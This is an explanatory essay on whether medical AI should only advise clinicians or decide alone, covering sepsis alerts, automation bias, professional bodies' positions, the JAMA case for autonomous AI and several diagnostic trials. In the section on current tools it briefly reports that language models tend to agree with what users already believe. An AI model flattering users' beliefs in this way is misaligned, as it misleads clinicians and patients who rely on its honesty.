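# Whether medical AI should only advise, and how organisations use it to replace human judgement

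## What makes an AI tool advisory, and when does its advice become the decision?

Medical AI is software that does part of the work of clinicians, or of the organisations that employ and pay them. It reads scans, estimates risks, drafts notes, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and sorts requests for payment. Hospitals and vendors usually describe it as advisory, meaning that it produces an output and a doctor, a nurse or an insurer's reviewer decides what to do with it.

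People disagree about whether medical AI should only advise, because on some tasks it may do better than the person it advises. An advisory tool may also stop being advisory in practice. Reviewing its output takes a trained person's time, and an organisation can save money by shortening or dropping the review while still marketing the tool as an adviser.

### What the tools do today

Many of the newer tools are *large language models* (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, which are AI systems that produce text in answer to a request. In training, an LLM learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a huge body of writing, and developers then tune it towards answers that people prefer. An LLM can summarise a long chart in seconds. It can also produce a fluent sentence that the chart does not support, which researchers call hallucination, and it tends to agree with what the user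 already believes. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes both faults as unsolved even where the model only explains medical terms.

Other clinical tools contain no language model. A typical alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, computes a risk score from the patient's record and notifies staff when the score crosses a threshold. Some systems now combine a risk score with a language model. The system in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* alerts a nurse directly when the risk score exceeds 0.75. Between 0.50 and 0.75, where false alarms are common, a language model first lists likely diagnoses. The system then notifies the nurse only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the model also identifies a suspected bacterial infection.

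Hospitals also use AI to listen to consultations and write the notes, monitor patients through wearable sensors and reorder the emergency department queue, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Doctors' offices use AI to prepare requests for *prior authorization*, the approval an insurer requires before treatment if it is to pay, and insurers use AI to review those requests.

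The best current figure for how many US doctors use AI comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 physicians answered in January and early February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had built at least one AI tool into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The headline figure is 81%, which the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), presents as the share of physicians who "use AI in their practices". That figure includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

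Physicians mostly use AI for reading and paperwork. In the survey, 39% used it for summaries of research and standards of care (up from 13% in 2024), 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% for chart summaries. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Physicians reported these figures themselves, and nobody checked them against what their employers had installed. A doctor may well not think of a risk score built into the record system as AI. In the same survey, 88% were at least mildly concerned about *deskilling*, the loss of a professional's own ability through reliance on a tool. Their concern was mostly for students and residents.

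### From information to action

AI outputs vary greatly in how much they can affect a patient without a person acting on them. Ye and colleagues sort medical LLMs into four levels, and at the highest the software prepares an action that needs a signature. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a classification that accompanies the billing codes US doctors use, also covers software that acts by itself. Combining the two classifications and merging the lowest two LLM levels gives a five-step scale. The fourth example in the table is invented so that it can use the same MRI scan.

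| Step | Clinical example | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The software explains what an MRI scan is, or extracts the medication list from a discharge note | Nothing happens |
| Recommendation | It advises, from a summary of the case, whether an MRI is appropriate for this patient | Nothing happens |
| Action after approval | It assembles earlier results, drafts the MRI order and queues it for sign-off | The order waits |
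| Action unless vetoed | It alerts the doctor and sends the order an hour later unless the doctor cancels it | The order goes out |
| Action alone | It adjusts a patient's oxygen flow, and staff review how it has performed | The adjustments continue |

At the third step, a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect, which is what people usually mean by a *human in the loop*. The last two steps are *autonomous AI*, whose output takes effect without a person approving each case. A pilot in Utah uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions, in an attempt to move this routine task towards autonomy.

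The right-hand column matters more than the names of the steps. An overworked doctor delays a scan on the third step, but orders one without having thought about it on the fourth.

In its billing rules, the American Medical Association uses "autonomous" more broadly. Its Level I covers software that reaches a diagnosis or recommends a treatment by itself, even though a physician must then implement or reject the recommendation. "Autonomous" here describes how the software gets from data to a conclusion. Who lets the conclusion take effect matters more to the patient, and by that measure Level I software is still advisory. Levels II and III correspond to the last two rows of the table.

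### Four tests of an advisory role

An *advisory tool* gives its output to a person who has the authority, time and information to decide otherwise. Many tools described as advisory do not meet this definition. A *de facto decision* is a formally advisory recommendation that the responsible person almost never examines or changes.

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, show how an AI system's advice can become a conscientious doctor's decision. They define the systems they discuss as advisory, then ask whether "they advise, doctors decide" is accurate. In their example, a junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. The department's guideline directs her to use an AI system, which she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% likelihood of condition A, 13% of condition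 B, and 11% for everything else. Condition A fits the history reasonably well, so she treats the patient for it. But the patient has condition E, for which that treatment is dangerous.

The decision was formally hers, but her department had told her to use the system, she had good reason to trust it, and she had little time. Holm and colleagues compare overruling it to overruling a senior colleague who has given advice over the phone. They describe *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation against other evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag.

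The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, treats a decision as "solely automated" when no human is meaningfully involved, as it explains in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*. A signature at the end of the process would not be enough to count as meaningful involvement. In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO also found evidence that organisations are inconsistent in how they put meaningful involvement into practice.

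A tool is still advisory if the person reviewing its output has time to form a view, sees information beyond that output, can override the tool's recommendation without penalty, and sometimes does.

Whether clinicians have time to consider an AI tool's advice depends partly on how many alerts they receive. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) counted 1.65 sepsis alerts per nurse per month at two emergency departments in San Diego, few enough for a nurse to think about each one. An intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimated about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, and that hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with its care teams. With LLMs, clinicians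 need the time to read and check the output. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) point out that even when AI writes a good report, the physician who answers for it must still spend considerable time verifying it. A hospital that bought the tool to save time therefore has a motive to cut the time spent on these checks.

A reviewer who sees only the AI's output can check only whether it sounds plausible, even with plenty of time. Under European guidance that Holm and colleagues cite, the reviewer should have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. That is easy enough at the bedside, where a nurse can see the patient and notice much that never enters the record. It is harder when the reviewer works from a file, and harder still when they work from an LLM's summary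 of it. If the summary omits a patient's kidney disease, a recommendation that fails to account for it will look fine to the reviewer.

Software can also appear to offer a second opinion when it is partly repeating the clinicians' own. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a large vendor of electronic records. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That figure fell to 63% with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

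Hospitals can discourage staff from overriding an AI tool by requiring approval to do so. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert for one of her patients was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukemia into account. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting, hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once a patient was flagged, and Beebe needed a physician's approval to depart from it. Such a rule favors the software's recommendation even if no nurse is ever disciplined, though one can see why a hospital would want a second person to check before a possible sepsis patient goes untreated.

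Another test is whether reviewers actually override the tool, which measures results rather than working conditions. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes early ICO guidance that called for monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone proves little, since people should rarely overrule a tool that is rarely wrong, so the override rate has to be compared with the error rate. If an audit finds that a tool erred in 50 of 1,000 cases and reviewers changed only one result, at least 49 errors went through and the review was close to worthless.

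When staff ignore most of a tool's output, they still make the decisions themselves but get little advice from it. In 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts.

### The same alert as advice and as an order

Sepsis alerts make a good worked example because many hospitals have them and their message is nearly always that the patient may have sepsis and delay is dangerous.

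Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with very low blood pressure and the computer system flagged her for sepsis. Under the hospital's protocol, he was supposed to give her a large dose of intravenous fluids immediately, Euronews (2025) reported. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. He refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

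This case shows how a warning can become an order without anyone changing the software. The software had produced a risk flag, which belongs on the second step of the scale at most, but the protocol attached a treatment to the flag and the charge nurse enforced the protocol. Hart had the relevant information and used it, but he could disagree only by refusing an instruction, and it took a physician who happened to be within earshot to settle the matter. The hospital declined to discuss the case and told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams. This is one nurse's account of one patient, so it can't show how often staff there simply gave the fluids.

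Clinicians who receive an alert from TREWS, a sepsis tool developed at Johns Hopkins, instead enter an evaluation of the patient and may conclude that there is no sepsis. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), some of whom have ties to the system's vendor, report two years of data from five hospitals in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the 31,591 alerts, and about half of all alerts within an hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. For more than 17,000 alerts, a clinician looked at the patient or the chart and did not confirm sepsis.

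After feedback from clinicians, the developers had also delayed the alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so that the person receiving it had something to check. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals, and physicians said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with the system. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," one emergency physician said. Another clinician was less comfortable, and had seen colleagues follow a tool's instructions and stop making their own assessments.

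The two hospitals ran different software, so this is not a controlled comparison, and TREWS may be the better product. But if the Henderson protocol were attached to TREWS, its alerts would start fluids for many patients in whom clinicians would not have confirmed sepsis, and a nurse who objected would be in Hart's position. A more accurate alert would put nurses in that position less often, but the protocol would still treat its alerts as orders.

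### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the debate over AI's proper role depends on two comparisons that are easy to confuse. *Augmentation* means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that a person with AI performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A hospital can have augmentation without synergy, in which case the AI would have done at least as well with nobody checking it.

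Some people think AI should only advise and a clinician should make every decision about a patient, which fits the American Medical Association's position that AI should "enhance—not replace—physicians". Others would let AI decide alone on any task where it makes fewer errors than clinicians, because a human check may then harm patients more than it helps them. A third group, including Zabolotnii and colleagues, would extend a system's autonomy step by step as evidence accumulates, in narrowly defined uses and under continued supervision.

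## Why do medical bodies say that AI should only advise?

The main medical organisations want clinicians to make all or nearly all decisions about patients. Only some of their reasons would stop applying if the software became good enough.

### What the three bodies recommend

In June 2024 the American College of Physicians (ACP), the largest medical specialty organisation in the United States, recommended that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". The policy paper behind that recommendation, *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024), accepts that AI may sometimes outperform clinicians. It still argues that a physician's training and observations should stay central, because flawed or incomplete data can cause the software to make errors, which can then mislead the doctor.

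ACP (2026) followed this with an ethics paper at the end of August. According to epocrates' synopsis, *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), ACP now accepts autonomous AI if it is used rarely, handles only simple, low-risk decisions, and always allows someone to bring in a clinician.

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term *augmented intelligence*, meaning software that adds to a clinician's thinking instead of replacing it. When the AMA passed its first policy on the subject, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld spoke of combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician". The American College of Physicians has also adopted the term for AI used in clinical decisions.

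The AMA set out its current view of the doctor's job in August, in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), developed with support from the Digital Medicine Society. The framework lists five lasting responsibilities: human connection, clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology, and training the next generation. The AMA writes that its aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and it wants physicians to help decide which work technology can safely take on. Its delegates were stricter at the 2026 annual meeting. Tanya Albert Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (2026) that they told the AMA to lobby for rules under which autonomous tools work only at the direction of the treating physician, and asked it to study how regulators might license such tools.

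The World Health Organization (WHO) is less categorical. Its guidance on general-purpose models, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), starts from six principles, the first of which is to "protect autonomy", meaning people's autonomy, including their ability to make informed decisions. It lists automation bias, loss of professional skills and problems with informed consent among the risks of using these models in diagnosis and care. *External facing* (Pujari, 2026), an entry on WHO's AI portal, is stricter and lists relying solely on AI for clinical decisions under "Not Allowed", but it appears to cover WHO's own use of AI, not its use by health systems.

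ACP and the AMA represent doctors, who could lose work and standing if AI decided alone. That is a reason to examine their arguments closely, though WHO has no such stake and shares many of their worries. None of the three sets out its reasoning as premises and a conclusion, but their documents contain material for five separate arguments.

### What the record leaves out

Good medical decisions often depend on something a clinician has to see, hear or ask about. Software works only from what someone has typed, recorded or volunteered, and current models do not reliably flag what is missing. A person who can examine and question the patient should therefore decide. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, knew to refuse the fluids because he had examined his patient.

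Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, give the most detailed recent version of this argument. They review other researchers' studies and report no new experiment. Their subtitle describes LLMs as "not yet safe for autonomous clinical decision support", but they limit the claim to triage (deciding how urgently a new patient needs care) with little or no clinician involvement. They exclude tools that advise clinicians.

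They illustrate the danger with an invented patient, a 41-year-old woman who reports a headache that began the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the model doesn't check how quickly it came on. It suggests a tension headache or migraine, advises against a lumbar puncture (which can detect such bleeding) and assigns her to routine follow-up. This answer is consistent with what she typed, but following it could leave a fatal bleed untreated.

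Sivanathan and colleagues report that Auger and Scott tested for this failure with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, the models reached the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time. When the history was cut to 20% of the full information, the share of consultations in which a model recognised that it could not yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and the models did not widen their list of possible diagnoses.

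Bean, Payne and colleagues found a similar gap with 1,298 members of the public and three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). The models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given a curated description, but in less than 34.5% when people described the problem in their own words. Participants did no better than a control group without AI. The models often named the right condition partway through the chat, but then failed to get the missing details or include that condition in the final decision.

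Another of the reviewed studies, by Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, tested models on 4,249 real decisions about how to manage a patient. In up to 22.2% of cases, the models' advice could have caused severe harm. Most of the errors (76.6%) were omissions, in which the model failed to recommend something the patient needed. A reviewer who checks each recommendation for mistakes could easily miss these omissions.

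One limit of these results is that the three models in the public trial all date from 2024. Sivanathan and colleagues also do not report how often doctors would commit themselves too early on the same sparse headache histories, so the size of the gap between doctors and models is unclear. Eight of the thirteen authors work at the company Atman Labs. They declare no conflict of interest and do not describe the company's business, so readers cannot judge whether it would gain from the conclusion.

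However, the review also contains good evidence that software can get better at asking about symptoms. In a randomised study of 13,917 people by Breda and colleagues, AI agents that conducted a systematic symptom interview before offering a diagnosis did better than chats that the user steered. Their lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians working from the same dialogue. Simply prompting a model to gather more history doesn't work as well, and in a study by Li and colleagues it lowered diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%.

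Brodeur and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 model outperformed attending physicians on real emergency department cases, even with the limited information available at triage. However, the model worked from notes that clinicians had written, and it was not significantly better than the physicians at including the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

The argument from missing information therefore supports restricting AI to advice until systems can collect the relevant facts about as well as a clinician can, perhaps with a nurse entering what the examination shows. The argument is already weak where the software receives nearly everything it needs. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a radiology commentary that favours AI "teammates" over AI doctors, makes an exception for low-risk, high-volume classification, such as reporting normal chest X-rays. The argument also counts against human reviewers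 who never meet the patient and work from the same file as the software.

### What the patient wants

Many illnesses have several defensible treatments, and the best one depends on what the patient cares about. A man with slow-growing prostate cancer may be able to choose between surgery, radiotherapy and regular monitoring. His choice depends on how he weighs the risk that the cancer will spread against the risk of incontinence. He has the right to make that choice, and software should not make it for him, because it would weigh the risks using weights that somebody else chose.

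In its 2026 paper, ACP asks for recommendations based on "the patient's individual needs and values", in the wording of RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026). ACP also holds that AI cannot appreciate a patient's values over time or form a therapeutic alliance, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). Patients also can't make an informed decision about a treatment they never hear of, and Daneshvar and colleagues worry that an AI tool's output might leave out a suitable one because of its cost.

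But this argument supports the patient's authority, which is different from the doctor's. An AI system could explain the options at length, ask what matters to the patient and leave the choice to them, while a hurried doctor might assume what the patient wants. Some patients might also prefer to let the software choose, though many currently would not. Psychiatric Times cites survey data from ACP's paper in which nearly 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI in their care. These attitudes may change, so they can't support a permanent rule.

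The argument applies less to diagnosis, because whether a bone is broken does not depend on what the patient wants. Setting the threshold for a screening test does involve values, since a lower threshold finds more cancers but also alarms more healthy people. However, a health system makes that choice in advance for everyone. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, makes a similar distinction in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Responding to a JAMA essay in favour of autonomous AI, he doubted that "simply performing a diagnostic test" counts as practising medicine. If he is right, the AMA has less reason to object when AI performs the test alone.

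Outside emergencies, no one should choose a treatment for a patient who is able to decide. This limit is permanent and applies to doctors as much as to software.

### One mistake, many patients

A widely used model tends to make the same mistake on every patient who fits a certain pattern, whereas different doctors make different mistakes. Running the model again will usually not reveal the error, so the final say should go to someone whose mistakes are independent of the model's. WHO similarly warns that biases in large models "could be automated throughout a health-care system".

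A small calculation shows what independence is worth. Suppose two readers each miss a share *p* of the cases of some disease, and their misses have correlation *ρ*. Both of them then miss a share

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

of the cases. If each misses 10% and their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), only 1% of cases get past both. At *ρ* = 0.5 the figure is 5.5%. At *ρ* = 1 it is 10%, and the second reader is useless.

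The correlation need not change the average number of mistakes. One model that misses 10% of cases misses as many patients, on average, as a hundred doctors who each miss 10%. But patients lose the benefit of a second opinion if it comes from the same model, and a bad update can harm patients in every hospital that uses the model at once.

A human reviewer helps only if they form their own view. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, whose work Sivanathan and colleagues review, studied an LLM that advised clinicians in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet it gave actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, most often about medication. Although the model only advised, clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those encounters, or about 4.6% of all encounters. Follow-up found no resulting harm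 to patients.

Shared mistakes are easier to find and fix than one doctor's. A doctor can repeat the same mistake for a whole career, whereas developers who correct a model can send the correction to every hospital that uses it. To find mistakes, hospitals could compare the model's outputs with those of a differently trained model, or have clinicians audit a random sample. Doctors can also share mistakes, since they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines.

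Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will still be shared, so the models will always need an outside check. That check could consist of audits and gradual release of updates, which may catch more mistakes than a person approving every case, especially if that person is tired and agrees with nearly everything.

### Patients unlike those in the tests

A test measures how a model performs on patients like those in the test. Many real patients are different, and a model may give no warning that a patient is unusual. A clinician who can recognise such patients should therefore make the decision.

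Sivanathan and colleagues show how much the patients in a test can differ from the people who walk into a clinic. Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, took histories from 100 urgent care patients before their visits. Triage staff had already established that none needed emergency care, and every patient had a single main complaint, spoke English and used a computer. In a study by Saenz and colleagues, an autonomous primary care system gave the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters in which its confidence passed a preset threshold. Agreement was 87.0% in the encounters that did not pass the threshold, which the 96.3% figure leaves out.

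There is little strong evidence on how medical AI performs with real patients. Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 evaluations of LLMs in health care and found that only 5% used data from real patient care. Chen and colleagues looked at 4,609 studies and found nineteen prospective randomised trials with real-world data. WHO also says that developers may update models only for use in high-income countries, which would leave poorer countries dependent on software that suits their patients less and less.

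A defender of autonomy can argue that if a system acts only above a confidence threshold and passes everyone else to a clinician, 96.3% is the relevant figure for the patients it handles. This argument depends on how well the threshold filters out the cases the system would get wrong, and a system may be confident but wrong about an unfamiliar kind of patient. The headache simulations give some reason to worry about that. Still, clinicians also do worse with unfamiliar kinds of patients, and ACP warns that keeping AI away from some groups can create a feedback loop that makes the software worse for those groups, as epocrates reports.

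The rule that AI should only advise depends on evidence, so it can end for each use and each group of patients once trials have included them. It can also return, because a hospital's patients and the software change. A system allowed to act alone would need monitoring for as long as it does so.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The argument from answerability rests on three premises:

1. When treatment harms a patient, someone owes that patient an explanation and should bear the consequences.
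2. Software can do neither. It can generate an explanation, but a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, and it can't lose a licence or pay damages.
3. People can properly answer only for decisions that they made or could have changed.

The ACP argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients, and the AMA lists accountability among the things patients need from physicians that "technology alone cannot" provide. A person should therefore make the decision.

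The argument's weak point is its assumption that someone can be held accountable only if a clinician approves each case. An implanted defibrillator gives a shock without a doctor's approval, and if it misfires, the manufacturer and the hospital can be held accountable. ACP itself wants AI developers to be accountable for how their models perform. Requiring a clinician's approval may also put the blame on the wrong person. The junior doctor in Holm and colleagues' example would have to answer for a diagnosis that her department had in effect told her to accept.

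The law on liability is unsettled, but the moral requirement that someone be answerable will remain however accurate the models become. An organisation could meet much of this requirement if it keeps records, explains its decisions and compensates the people it harms. But it would be worse than a good doctor who knew the case at giving a patient an honest account of a mistake.

### Courts, welfare and other decisions

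In health policymaking too, WHO recommends that AI support human judgement rather than replace it, according to Digital Watch's *WHO outlines opportunities and risks of AI in health policy*.

The problem of missing information also applies outside medicine. A welfare office that works only from a form may not learn that a claimant can't climb the stairs to her flat, and a judge may learn something from questioning a witness that no transcript contains. Shared mistakes may be even more dangerous in welfare than in medicine, because a faulty rule can cut off benefits to every claimant in a category on the same day, and most of them will have nobody like a bedside nurse to notice the mistake.

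Being answerable for decisions matters more when the decision-maker has power over people who did not ask for its help. Someone who loses their liberty or income needs reasons they can challenge, from an official who can reverse the decision. This partly applies to health insurance. Henry reports that when an insurer uses AI to refuse coverage, the AMA wants the insurer to disclose the clinical logic, the evidence and the version history of the tool.

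The argument from consent is the most specific to medicine, because patients can refuse treatment. Defendants can't refuse a sentence, and benefits claimants don't choose the eligibility rules. The values that matter in sentencing and benefits decisions are mostly public ones, which legislators should set. The therapeutic alliance between doctor and patient also has no close equivalent in a benefits office.

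Tests on unfamiliar cases are also harder to run outside medicine. Doctors often discover a missed diagnosis when the patient gets worse or a biopsy comes back. If a court jails someone before trial because software rates him as dangerous, nobody finds out what he would have done if released. A rule that AI should only advise until it proves reliable could therefore last much longer in courts than in hospitals. The rule would usually do less harm in courts too, because a bail hearing can wait an hour for a judge to read the file, while a patient with a bleed around the brain may not be able to wait that long.

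## Why do others say that AI should decide alone where it performs better?

If a clinician's check adds more errors than it removes, patients are better off without it. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and his son Neal made this argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in August 2026 in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal. They reject the association's view that AI should assist a doctor who leads. They expect AI alone to outperform doctors on many mental tasks, even doctors who use AI.

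### The argument in *JAMA*

The essay concerns five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and colleagues reviewed articles published since January 2024 and concluded that LLMs already rival or outperform licensed physicians at all five. They leave surgery, childbirth and colonoscopy to people, because robots cannot yet do this work alone.

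Supporters of this view expect AI's lead over doctors to grow, because models are improving quickly and doctors who rely on AI may lose some of their skill. If they are right about deskilling, using AI as an adviser gradually makes doctors less able to check its advice.

Their most contested claim is that when AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, it is also better than the two together. A doctor who stays to correct the AI's mistakes would then make care worse. They base this on meta-analyses of human-AI teams and explain it partly by *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that they cite evidence that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion leads doctors to overrule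 the AI when it is right, which is roughly the opposite of automation bias, where they defer to the AI and add nothing to it.

The forecast is more cautious than some of the headlines about it. Emanuel and colleagues write that superior autonomous AI will "likely be ready to be deployed" for real medical tasks "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". That does not mean it will be in use by then, and epocrates notes that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician. Emanuel and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies found doctors did as well as AI or better, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder.

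### When a check makes things worse

Emanuel argued in an interview (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it has very few mistakes to find and many chances to introduce new ones.

The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the doctor corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *s* of its right ones. The check reduces the number of errors only if

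*ec* > (1 − *e*)*s*.

Suppose a doctor checks an AI's answers and corrects half of the wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, her check helps as long as she changes fewer than about 5.6% of the right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, she has to change fewer than about one in 2,000 of the right answers, and few people are that careful.

But an AI that outperforms the doctor can still make fewer errors when she checks its decisions. Suppose that the AI errs in 10% of cases and the doctor, working alone, would err in 20%. If she corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 3% of its right answers, the two together err in 7.7% of cases. The doctor has to know when to step in, which is easier when she can see something that the software can't, like the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed in Nevada. Some errors are also more serious than others, so preventing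 one fatal dose may justify several needless blood tests.

Emanuel and colleagues also point to chess, where AI alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers by 2017. Chess suits their argument unusually well because the computer has complete information about the position, whereas a medical record lacks some of the relevant information about a patient.

### Who stands to gain

Two of the four authors have a large financial interest in autonomous medical AI. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and also has money in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that Neal Khosla runs. Southwick quotes Neal Khosla as saying that Curai's mission was to prove that AI could outperform people at the core mental work of medicine. The company still has a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. Emanuel was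 initially sceptical, and for years he dismissed Vinod Khosla's prediction that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035.

The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing the essay. The oncologist Vinay Prasad agrees that its authors profit from AI companies, but replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. This is a fair complaint about *JAMA*, but it doesn't make the essay more trustworthy. Prasad would be happy for *JAMA* to publish a rebuttal by someone without a conflict of interest alongside every such article, if it did the same for articles on drugs and devices.

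The essay's evidence has a similar problem. Microsoft's own staff tested its diagnostic system, and K Health paid for the main study of its own product.

### Fifty-six hard cases

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test of step-by-step diagnosis. The doctor or AI system taking the test starts with two or three sentences about a patient and has to ask for everything else. A language model with access to the full case answers questions and supplies test results, inventing plausible ones where the original report has none. Once the test-taker commits to a diagnosis, another model marks it against the published answer. Each medical test and each visit has a price.

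Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator has one language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one picks tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used without these roles, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

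Twenty-one generalist doctors with a median of 12 years' experience attempted the 56 most recent cases. They were right 19.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2,963 per case, and the best of them reached 41%. Across all 304 cases, the orchestrator using o3 was right 79.9% of the time at about $2,400 per case, and a more expensive version that combined several panels reached 85.5%. Nori and colleagues found comparable accuracy on the 56 cases the doctors attempted. Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, since o3 alone reached 78.6%, and the orchestrator mainly reduced the cost.

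The doctors worked without help they would normally have. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, AI and other outside sources because the answers were available online. The doctors also had no colleagues to consult, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. In practice, a family doctor would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The fourfold advantage is therefore over generalists working alone from memory, and the experiment did not test how a hospital team would have done.

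None of the patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. A system that is quick to suspect rare diseases would do well on this test, but in an ordinary clinic it might send healthy people for biopsies. The experiment also had no group of doctors using the orchestrator, so it offers no evidence that a doctor's check would lower the score.

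### Insulin advice from a smart speaker

People with type 2 diabetes who start on long-acting insulin need frequent dose changes, but many see a clinician only every three to six months. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomised 39 patients at four Stanford clinics to usual care or to a voice assistant on an Amazon smart speaker. Each day, patients in the assistant group reported their blood sugar and recent insulin use, and the assistant told them what dose to take. The results cover the 32 patients who completed enrolment.

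Half of the assistant group reached their optimal dose within 15 days. Fewer than half of the usual-care group had reached theirs when the trial ended after 56 days. By then, 81% of the assistant group had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. No one in either group had an episode of severely low blood sugar.

The trial's main results concern the health of real patients, but they give little support to the claim that AI has better medical judgement than doctors. The assistant followed fixed rules, and a clinician had chosen the dosing protocol for each patient. Nayak and colleagues state that they did not design the technology to let AI decide the dose independently. The assistant did better largely because it adjusted each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, compared with 1.6 times in usual care. A nurse with the same protocol and time for a daily phone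 call might have done as well. With 16 patients in each group, the trial was also too small to reveal rare harms.

A more sophisticated tool, *ABC4D*, had a less impressive result in its trial. It adapts mealtime insulin doses to each patient with type 1 diabetes. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that it controlled blood sugar no better than a calculator that doesn't adapt, and that patients accepted fewer of its recommendations. The two trials involved different kinds of diabetes, and the analysis of the second included only 33 patients. Still, the comparison suggests that frequent attention may matter more than sophisticated software.

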